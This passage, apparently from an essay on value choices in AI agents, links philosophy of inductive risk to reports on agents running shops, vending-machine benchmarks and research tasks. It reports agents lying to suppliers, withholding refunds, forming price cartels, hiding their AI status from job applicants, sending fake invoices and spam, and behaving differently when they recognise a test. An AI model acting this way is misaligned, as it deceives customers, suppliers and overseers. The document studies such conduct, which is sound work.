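Jeffrey agreed that scientists who accept hypotheses must make value judgements, and concluded that they should report how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting any, and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that was safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will give either the doctor or the vet the wrong advice. If the scientist reports a probability, each of them can consider how bad a mistake would be for their own patient. On this view the bookshop's agent should report a probability of 0.7 and let the owner decide about Thursdays.

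Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He seems to have the better case on this narrow point, since a bookmaker can offer odds on a horse without first accepting a theory about what the odds really are. But Jeffrey counted Rudner's argument among the weightiest difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

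Douglas's rat liver case is a more serious problem for him. A regulator who receives a probability based on the tumour counts can't undo the pathologists' decisions about borderline growths, and may never hear of them. Similarly, the bookseller can't tell from the figure of 0.7 that it would have been 0.5 if the agent had left out the festival week. The agent could report the result both ways, which is worth doing for the few choices that make a large difference, but a long task may involve hundreds of choices. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that people who advise policy makers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, even though critics were right to find fault with Rudner's original argument.

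Isaac Levi raised a different objection in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960). He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought they could do so without considering practical consequences. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) explains that Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it, since a person can accept one without any practical aim. On Levi's view, inquiry also has its own standards for when evidence suffices, and scientists committed to them need make no further value judgements. Audi applies the distinction to Rudner's drug, arguing that a scientist may accept that it isn't toxic and still refuse to support its general use until there is more evidence.

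This is a good defence of an agent that only has to say whether Thursday takings rose. The rules for comparing eight weeks of sales with the same weeks last year existed before the task, and they don't favour the staff over the shop. Audi grants that adopting a standard of evidence involves some evaluation, but sees no reason why that evaluation must be moral.

Both objections are much weaker when the agent has to act. If it controls the staff rota, it must either keep the shop open on Thursday evening or close it; it can't open the shop 70% of the way. Jeffrey himself wrote that a gambler can adjust the size of a bet, but a skater can't arrange to fall only partly through the ice. Waiting for more evidence doesn't avoid the choice, because the shop is still either open late or closed in the meantime, and that may be a mistake that is already doing harm.

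Neither side in this debate denied that decisions about action need values. Jeffrey allowed that a scientist might decide each case separately, based on how bad each possible mistake would be in that case. Audi treated whether to act as a separate and sometimes moral question, which scientists answer as responsible people and not as scientists. Both kept values out of the investigator's work by leaving them to whoever acts on the results. An agent that both investigates and acts still needs some source for how bad each mistake would be. The owner could tell it in advance, for example by saying that she would rather lose £100 than waste one assistant's evening, or the agent could hand the choice back to her. If she has told it, the agent only has to calculate the threshold, because she has already made the value choice.

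### Framing choices that do not depend on values

Some of an agent's choices may not be value choices. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the argument from inductive risk to machine-learning programs, and argues that values enter through design choices inside the programs as well as through their data and uses. Sterkenburg (2025) finds something unsatisfying in the blanket claim that such choices are value-laden from beginning to end. Machine-learning textbooks give reasons for preferring one algorithm to another that seem to concern only how well it learns from data.

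For similar reasons, people who want different things from the shop would make many framing choices in the same way. If the Thursday trial ran in December, comparing it with November would mislead everybody, because bookshops sell more before Christmas. The previous December is a better comparison whether the reader cares about profit or about the staff. Leaving out a payment that the accounts record twice, or noticing that two of the "slow-selling titles" are the same book, also affects what the problem looks like, and is also right whichever of these the reader cares about.

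An agent can also discard a plan without making a value choice if another plan is at least as good in every respect that matters to anyone, and better in at least one. Suppose it finds a plan D that earns £50,000 a year, keeps seven jobs, allows 25 events and takes 30 hours of the owner's week. Plan C takes the same hours but earns less, keeps fewer jobs and allows fewer events, so nobody who cares only about these four things has a reason to prefer it. This holds only if the table includes everything people care about. If plan D depended on selling the poetry shelves, the assistant who loves poetry would have a reason to keep plan C.

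Sometimes people with different values make the same choice. The two owners with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1 disagree about late opening only while the probability that it pays is between those figures. If another eight weeks of sales data raised that probability to 0.95, both would keep the late hours, and the agent could do so without taking sides. Agents can therefore sometimes avoid a value choice by collecting more evidence, but more evidence would not let them avoid the one between plans A, B and C.

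## How AI agents frame the task of running a business

In April 2026 an AI agent opened a real shop, Andon Market, with instructions almost as short as the bookseller's in the invented example. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, had signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and handed the premises to Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist (2026), a local news site, the only conditions were that Luna spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Otherwise it could "do whatever it wanted" with the space, according to the company's launch post, as quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. The founders didn't expect the shop to be lucrative.

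### A shop with two instructions

The founders had supplied two parts of a frame, profit as a measure of success and a budget as a constraint. They hadn't said what to sell, how soon to make a profit, or how much weight to give the interests of staff and neighbours.

Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market, chose the store's concept, prices, stock and staff, and hired a muralist to paint its logo, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The store sells art prints, books, games, candles, stationery and artisan food, and gives visitors a free cup of coffee. Its website describes it as a "curated lifestyle boutique" and says "We believe in the analog". Luna could have opened a grocery or a shoe repair shop instead.

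Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It didn't tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's summary of the launch post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, which limits the harm Luna's decisions can do to them.

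Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes how Luna and the company divide decisions. Luna makes dozens a day, including prices, orders and staff schedules, mostly without human input. It refers broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties" to people it calls the Board, so Luna decides which questions are uncertain enough to ask about. If an agent is confident that a boutique is the right kind of shop, it has no reason to ask.

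The shop has done badly so far. Luna forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes a place that looked like any other boutique, with "mediocre home decor". In August, after repeated warnings, Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, as *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

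By mid-September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate reporter whose account appears in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found nobody else in the shop. Andon Labs still expects a profit eventually. It blames high rent and wages, and thinks the shop improves with each new model, according to technews's *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026), a Japanese summary of a company post. The founders' two conditions set no time horizon, so it is unclear whether five months of losses under a three-year lease count as failure.

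### Vending machines and a fixed score

Andon Labs began with much smaller businesses. In 2025, it worked with Anthropic to put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office, an experiment called Project Vend. The agent's task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes this from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Anthropic reported that the agent charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, and that customers talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic later attributed the early failures partly to missing tools and gave the agent better ones, such as a customer database. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to technews.

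Andon Labs' main test, *Vending-Bench 2*, is a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The model searches for suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. The run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat the model, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. According to the prompt, only the bank balance at the end of the year will count. The prompt therefore fixes the measure of success, the time horizon and the stopping point, but leaves the model to decide which constraints apply and whether suppliers' and customers' interests count.

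In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can see one another's prices, exchange private emails and trade goods or money, but each has its own score. The table gives average balances in the single-player test, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and describes agents' conduct in the single-player test or Arena.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
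|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods that nobody had charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

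Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. The model then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

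Models withheld refunds for the same purpose. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success in its review of the year, according to an unofficial summary by Claude World.

Price-fixing has varied a lot between versions of Claude. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors, and found none of the other deceptions seen in those earlier models. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did.

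Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations it uses internally, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is weak evidence of a difference, because with so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to form cartels, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination.

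*Vending-Bench* scores don't track honesty, as the table shows, and a larger study of the Arena found the same. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 runs. Lukas Petersson, one of the four authors, co-founded Andon Labs. They used an AI judge to look for threats, price-fixing, manipulation and false claims, and a program to check factual claims against the simulator's records. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false claims, and found such emails in every run. A model's rank by profit didn't predict how often it sent them. The odds of an email being misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when it was replying to a misaligned email. These are only correlations, but if agents had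 decided at the start of the year which constraints to respect, their honesty should not have varied with their stock.

### What the instructions said about conduct

Li and colleagues checked whether the prompts had told the agents to cheat. A program could read 52 of the 58 archived prompts, and none of those contained any term related to deception or collusion. The agents were told to run their businesses profitably, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited lying.

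Claude Mythos Preview played the Arena under a prompt that threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about that model. The threat gives an agent another reason to win, so its conduct is hard to compare with that of a model told only about its bank balance. The counts of 9 and 4 cartels come from separate simulations, so they can't be treated as results of the standard Vending-Bench prompt either.

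To find out how much the instruction matters, researchers have to vary it and keep the rest of the task the same. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) did this with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The agents played a pricing game that economists call the Bertrand game, in which each firm sets a price in every round and customers divide themselves between the firms. For two equally good products, a simple version of the paper's formula gives the first firm this share of customers:

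e^((a − p1)/μ) / (e^((a − p1)/μ) + e^((a − p2)/μ) + 1)

Here p1 and p2 are the two prices, a is how attractive the products are, and a larger μ means customers care less about price. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing.

Suppose 1,000 people visit two shops each day, each product costs the shops £1, a is 2 and μ is 0.25. If both shops charge £1.47, each earns about £222, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. If both charge £1.92, each earns about £337. But if one cuts its price to £1.60, it earns about £405 and the other only £173. Because each shop can gain by undercutting the other, economists have thought high prices hard to sustain unless firms talk to each other. When firms keep prices high without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion, and it is largely legal.

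The DeepSeek agents tended towards tacit collusion when their prompts showed no intention to collude, and still did when the prompts told them not to. Whether they broke that instruction depends on what "do not collude" means. An agent could take it to forbid agreements with rivals, which these agents never made, or to require the price it would charge if it expected no cooperation, which is £1.47 in the example. An owner who added the instruction to stay within the law would probably mean the first, and one who wanted to be fair to customers might mean the second.

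The same paper steered the agents' reasoning towards either extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model that read the reasoning couldn't detect the difference. An owner may therefore be unable to tell from her agent's reasoning which interpretation it used. However, DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and newer models may respond better to such an instruction. Opus 5.5 refused to collude in the Arena even though it had no such instruction.

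### Frames, misconduct and mistakes

An agent's odd decision can be a choice between legitimate frames, misconduct, or a lapse of competence. Only the first supports the argument about framing, because it involves choosing between readings of the instruction that the owner could reasonably have meant. If the owner would clearly have rejected a decision as dishonest or foolish, her instruction didn't leave it open in this sense.

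Many of the failures were lapses, such as having no staff on opening day, which nobody who asks for a profitable shop wants. The agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

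An agent's description of a lapse can make it look like a way of framing the task. Opus 4.8 also priced its Coke well above its rivals' in the Arena and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". The high price was a mistake, even though a real shop might sensibly choose to be a premium one, because the prompt had already made the bank balance the only measure of success and Arena customers nearly always buy the cheapest option.

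The invented quotes and withheld refunds are misconduct. An owner who asks for the highest possible balance leaves the agent to decide what to stock, but law and ordinary commercial custom already rule out lying to suppliers about prices. *AM-Bench* found that constraints are the part of a frame that agents most easily overlook, but recognising a constraint and breaking it is different from overlooking it. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

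The cartels may involve framing, because deciding whether a task is a game or a business is a framing choice. The agents could be defended as playing a game. Poker players are allowed to bluff, and an agent scored only on money might reasonably treat suppliers as opponents. Opus 4.8 reasoned along these lines when it noted that the simulation allowed messages to competitors and had no stated rule against coordinating prices. It then joined a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. But the cartels are poor evidence for the argument, because the same behaviour could come from a belief that nobody was real or from a willingness to break the law.

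The choice of a boutique is cleaner evidence because it was legal, it deceived nobody, and the instruction plainly allowed it. The instruction also allowed many other kinds of shop, which would have served different people. This supports premise 1, that somebody has to choose the frame when the instruction leaves it open.

It supports premise 2 less well. Luna may have picked a boutique only because it forecast that a boutique would earn the most. That would be a factual judgement, and apparently a bad one. Its stated belief in the analog could be marketing. Luna made a value judgement only if it preferred such a shop for its own sake or gave weight to something other than money, and the shop's website isn't enough evidence of either. The founders had also given Luna explicit permission to choose, so whether its frame was faithful depends on how much that permission covers.

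The decision not to tell job applicants that an AI would manage them involves values more clearly. It helped the shop hire but disadvantaged applicants who might have wanted to know, and more data about the San Francisco labour market would not settle how much that disadvantage should count. But the decision is less clearly legitimate, since many owners would regard it as deceptive. So the decision at Andon Market that most clearly fits premise 1 is not the one that most clearly fits premise 2.

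*Make Me a Million-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in December 2026, is a newer experiment that gave three models a similar instruction. Each model thought up and ran five real businesses, and each business began with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The same model could choose very different businesses. The benchmark's page lists Santa Picked Up, Translated by Tomorrow and Same Day Funeral Programs among Claude Fable 5.2's five.

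All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Google's Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost $256. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but still won, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, but Andon Labs thought this came more from pessimism than from data.

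If the pessimism was unfounded, Astra made a mistake that happened to turn out well. The framing of the task also matters. Caution may well be the best way to maximise profit over 77 hours, but someone who puts $1,000 into a new business usually expects to lose money in the first week, and would want the agent to find out whether anybody will buy the product. Two owners with the same forecasts could be willing to risk different losses for that information, partly because they feel differently about risk.

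### Simulated suppliers and real ones

Much of the evidence about misconduct comes from simulations, which the models often identify as simulations. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If agents lie only when they judge that nobody involved is real, the rate of lying in the Arena overstates how often they would lie to a real wholesaler.

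Awareness of the test can also make an agent behave better. Andon Labs quotes Opus 4.8 declining to collude in one case because collusion was "probably against the rules", and thinks that the model was usually afraid of consequences when it behaved well. Such an agent might behave worse in a real market if it expected no one to check. By November, Fable 5.2 had recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details of the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and finished twelfth. Its score partly measures how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

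Tests with real money suggest that at least some of the misconduct carries over. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to "make as much money as possible". Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The researchers voided the invoices immediately, and no agent earned anything. Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

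In Bottleneck Labs' earlier test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a model received a working iPhone app and the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." It lied and sent spam as well, and after 24 hours the app had grown from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. These were short runs under prompts that demanded as much as possible, so they can't show how often an agent with a more ordinary instruction would cheat. They also can't show whether agents would form cartels, which need competitors who can reach an agreement.

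The boutique depends much less on this question, because Luna had a real lease and real applicants when it chose what kind of shop to run and what kind of employer to be. But a single shop can't show whether Luna's choice reflects a lasting preference of the model. To learn that, Andon Labs would have to give the same instruction to many agents in similar premises and count how many also decided to sell candles.

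## How AI agents frame the task of doing research

An agent asked to "do some research on bookshops" has to decide which question to ask, how to analyse the data and what to report. Researchers can give the same task to hundreds of agents and compare the results, because research tasks are much cheaper to repeat than Luna's boutique. An agent in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) needed about 15 minutes and $1.68 to analyse a large survey, whereas Andon Labs would have to sign many more leases to learn whether the boutique reflects a lasting preference.

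### Which question to ask

So far, people seldom let agents choose the research question. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) is an ordinary coding agent with a long instruction document, which includes a sentence or two on where to look for a research question. The agent lists candidate questions, chooses one, carries out the study on a laptop and writes the paper, with no research advice from a person. Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, revising the Japanese instructions between runs.

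The instructions for the first run did not specify a field. The agent thought of two mathematical questions, chose a variant of the puzzle about how likely two people are to share a birthday, and used about 12 minutes of its three hours. The instructions for the second through tenth runs set the field to computer science. The table gives Fujimura's counts for the last eight runs, leaving out a few questions on other subjects.

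| Run | What the instructions said about where to look | Model | AI models or research practice | Computer systems | Societal problems | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 7 | Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 8 | Same | GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 9 | Computer science, for people in the field to read | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
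| 10 | Same | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| 11 | No field, with a hint about societal problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 12 | Same hint, starting from new technologies | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| 13 | Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The largest change came in run 11, when Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting themes such as "discovering societal problems using open data". Questions about societal problems went from none to 14 out of 15. The study the agent chose to carry out changed from saving computer time to monitoring drinking water for PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants.

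Fujimura presents these counts as observations, not controlled comparisons. Other parts of the instructions changed in every version, the model sometimes changed too, and no run removed the field without adding the hint. Some of the smaller changes in the counts are probably chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's questions about AI and research practice fell from four to none when the instructions named human readers, but there were three in the next run with the same wording.

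A sentence about societal problems predictably leads to questions about societal problems. The sentence about readers is more worrying, because someone who tells an agent that future AI agents will read its paper may be thinking about how clearly it should write, and may not expect most of its questions to be about AI. Fujimura concludes that leaving the question to an AI makes the human choice of area small and explicit, but a person can also make that choice by accident.

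The two models also differed when the research area was the same. In run 13, 14 of Opus 5.5's 15 questions used Japanese institutions and data, and it chose to study machine translation of the new names for Japan's weather warnings. None of GPT-6.1 Sol's questions used Japanese data, and in run 12 it chose to study forecasts based on traces of disease in sewage. Opus 5.5 may have inferred from the language of the instructions that the person wanted something useful in Japan. It had also chosen to study tracking on Japanese local-government websites in run 3.

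This is a better example of a value choice than anything Luna did. Both studies were legal and honest, and the instructions allowed both. People who agreed on what each study would find could still disagree about whether to help Japanese forecasters or health officials elsewhere. But this compares only two single runs, and some wording outside the area setting also differed.

Other choices look more like lapses. In run 10, seven of the 15 questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, which matched the limits that the instructions had placed on the agent's own work. Being short of disk space while doing the research would not justify choosing those questions.

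After the development runs, Fujimura froze the system and ran it five more times in English. Four of the five studies used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images. Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure, which called for recent technology with public outputs and public answers for checking those outputs.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, call the preference for easy questions the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. They put six agents at a time into Station, a simulated research community, and gave them the main questions of three published papers but not the findings. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. They also proposed questions that the papers had not covered. Du and Chung asked an author of one paper to rate 24 of these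 questions. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or a 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

These low scores mostly reflect the agents' lack of skill. The agents and the author were both trying to explain how a game-playing AI plans its moves, and whether a detail helps explain that is largely a matter of fact. But one person gave the scores, and that person had already chosen a different way to study the question.

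Values mattered more to the result on another of the three papers, a study of how a type of neural network stores information over time. Agents often tried to improve the network's memory, whereas the paper had explained how the network remembers and forgets. Du and Chung acknowledge that the agents' direction was scientifically valuable, but it contributed to a lower score, with agents recovering 41.9% of the findings. An engineer who wanted a better memory might have preferred the agents' choice.

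### One model choosing questions for many people

An agent that tends to choose questions that are easy to check gives whoever delegated the task a duller report. This tendency can also affect what whole fields study if thousands of people use the same few models.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how varied agents' ideas are. They generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas, from infectious disease to supply chains, using five models and five frameworks, which are programs that lead a model through steps such as searching the literature and criticising its own drafts. Each idea started from five published papers. Another program turned every idea into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two vectors u and v is

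1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they diverge. The average distance between two ideas in the same area was 0.554 for agents and 0.599 for human papers, so the agents' ideas were about 7.5% less spread out. Using several models helped only a little. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap.

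The agents mostly kept the questions they found in the five papers. Only 10.5% of their ideas included a question that wasn't in the papers, while 90.4% included a new method. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the largest, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas. Some of the gap may also come from style, since machine-written proposals tend to sound alike.

Newer models still sometimes choose the same experiments. Kanke gave six of them seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments inspired by each. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of copies. For a paper about making language models produce text faster, the four larger models, both alone and as teams, all first wrote the same experiment, which checked the paper's argument that its method is correct. Of the 415 experiments, 44% matched obvious next steps that the models had listed from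 the papers alone.

But the models also tended to run different kinds of experiments. According to AI reviewers, 33 of Opus 5.5's 65 completed experiments checked one of the paper's own claims, compared with 8 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 69. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's experiments built on the paper instead. Someone worried about errors in published work would prefer experiments that check claims, while someone who wants new results would prefer ones that build on the paper. Part of the difference may be skill, because the reviewers also found that GPT-6.1 Sol had many more non-obvious ideas. However, they recommended a larger follow-up study more often for experiments by Opus 5.5 and its sibling Fable 5.1 than for those by the two leading OpenAI models.

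Uniform framing can do harm even if each choice is sensible. Suppose 200 booksellers each ask an agent for "some research on bookshops" and write nothing else. Half of them would most like to know about profit, 30% about bookshops as meeting places and 20% about how owners can work less. If the agent can't tell them apart, it does best to assume profit every time, which suits 100 of them. Choosing at random in the same proportions would suit only about 76, since 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. But then nobody studies meeting places or working hours when the agent always assumes profit. Two hundred human advisers with different backgrounds would probably have suited fewer booksellers, but between them they would have covered all three subjects.

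An evaluator who looks at one report at a time can't see this downside. There may also have been no decision by anyone that bookselling research should be about profit. The model's developer may never have thought about bookshops, and a new version of the model could change the subject of all 200 reports even if no bookseller had changed her mind.

How much this matters depends on how much people tell the agent. Fujimura's runs suggest that even one sentence about the area can change most of an agent's questions, so booksellers who describe their interests should get more varied research. Those who write less rely more on the model's default. Human researchers also crowd into fashionable subjects, and the gap that Tang and Yang measured is not enormous. But some researchers usually ignore a fashion, whereas every copy of a model shares the same default and may follow it.

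### How to analyse the data

Agents, like people, can disagree about the answer even when somebody else has chosen the question. In one study, 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents on the football data and two other datasets, one from an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down and one from surveys of American voters. The researchers specified the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate for each dataset. The agents still had to decide which records to drop, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

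Bertran and colleagues ran four models under five personas, which are instructions about what attitude to take. One persona was neutral, one told the agent to suspect that the hypothesis was false, and one told it to start out convinced that the hypothesis was true. The fourth told the agent to search through many possible analyses for the strongest defensible support for the hypothesis. The fifth set the same task, but added a warning in capital letters that the agent must succeed by whatever means and an order not to mention the exercise in its report.

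Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed a check by an AI auditor. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported was higher under the fifth persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the voter surveys and 66 on the programming experiment. Most of this gap came from the two personas told to seek confirmation. Expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference alone. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the fifth persona and 23% under the neutral one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

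The largest gaps are therefore weak evidence that agents bring their own values. An agent that hunts for a favourable result because it was told to is pursuing the principal's aim, however bad that aim is. The spread of results within each persona is more relevant to ordinary users. On the voter surveys, results varied widely within every persona, and even analyses that passed the audit differed on the direction of the effect. Many of the choices behind this spread are technical, such as how to treat missing records, and some have a better answer that a more skilled analyst would find. But deciding how strong the evidence must be to call the hypothesis supported can be a value choice, because of inductive risk.

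Miao and colleagues found a stronger effect from beliefs alone. They studied four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. In a short paragraph, they told each agent what it believed. They also instructed every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and told none to reach a particular result. Agents with opposite beliefs still tended to report different, often opposite, conclusions. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A gap of 0.008 remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

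Part of the reason may be that these agents searched for longer. Each one ran ten rounds of ten analyses and chose one of the hundred to report. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap grew in later rounds. Bertran and colleagues' agents worked for an hour at most, and their neutral, sceptical or convinced instructions did not require them to try so many alternatives. The studies also used different models and measured different things, so this explanation is only a guess. Freedom to choose what to estimate does not explain the difference, because the gap persisted when Miao and colleagues fixed that choice in advance.

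The agents' notes show how the gap could grow. An agent with anti-immigration beliefs found a small negative effect and treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent found almost the same effect, suspected that it came from other differences between countries, and adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable in isolation, but the agents went wrong by questioning the result or accepting it based on their beliefs.

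That is more a failure of method than a value choice. Whether immigration reduces support for welfare is a factual question, and wanting one answer is no reason to test the other more harshly. A principal can cause this failure unintentionally. If the bookseller mentions that she has always thought opening late is profitable, her agent may look harder for flaws in figures that suggest it isn't, even though she still wants to know whether it is.

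### What to report

The agents widened the gap further by choosing what to report. On all four questions, the analysis an agent finally selected fitted its assigned belief better than the average analysis from its last round. A reader would struggle to notice this, since an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 final analyses. Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority of the reviewers passed 78% of those.

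Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, to show how unusual a reported result is. Let t be the reported result, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a large set that passed review. Then

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t)

Suppose agents produce 1,000 sound analyses of the bookshop's Thursday trial, and only 20 give a gain as high as the one in the report. The m-value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. If researchers picked their analyses at random from the set, about 5% of those analyses would have an m-value below 0.05. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses did. The comparison set for the immigration question cost about $100.

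The m-value can reveal when an agent picked the most flattering of a hundred analyses, but not when its question was too narrow. If every agent in the comparison measured only takings, a report on takings could look typical even though none of them had counted the staff's lost evenings. The comparison also has any other blind spots that the agents share.

A report may leave out ordinary decisions too. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code and written reports of 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses, and did the same for human teams' work on the same data. The text alone was enough to recover about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the text.

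These agents described their work somewhat more fully than people did, though only 19 human teams supplied code for the comparison. Leaving a decision out of a report can be a lapse or a sensible way to keep it short. The omission involves values when the decision affects some people differently from others, as when an agent excludes the weeks when staff were ill without telling the owner.

### From a question to a finished paper

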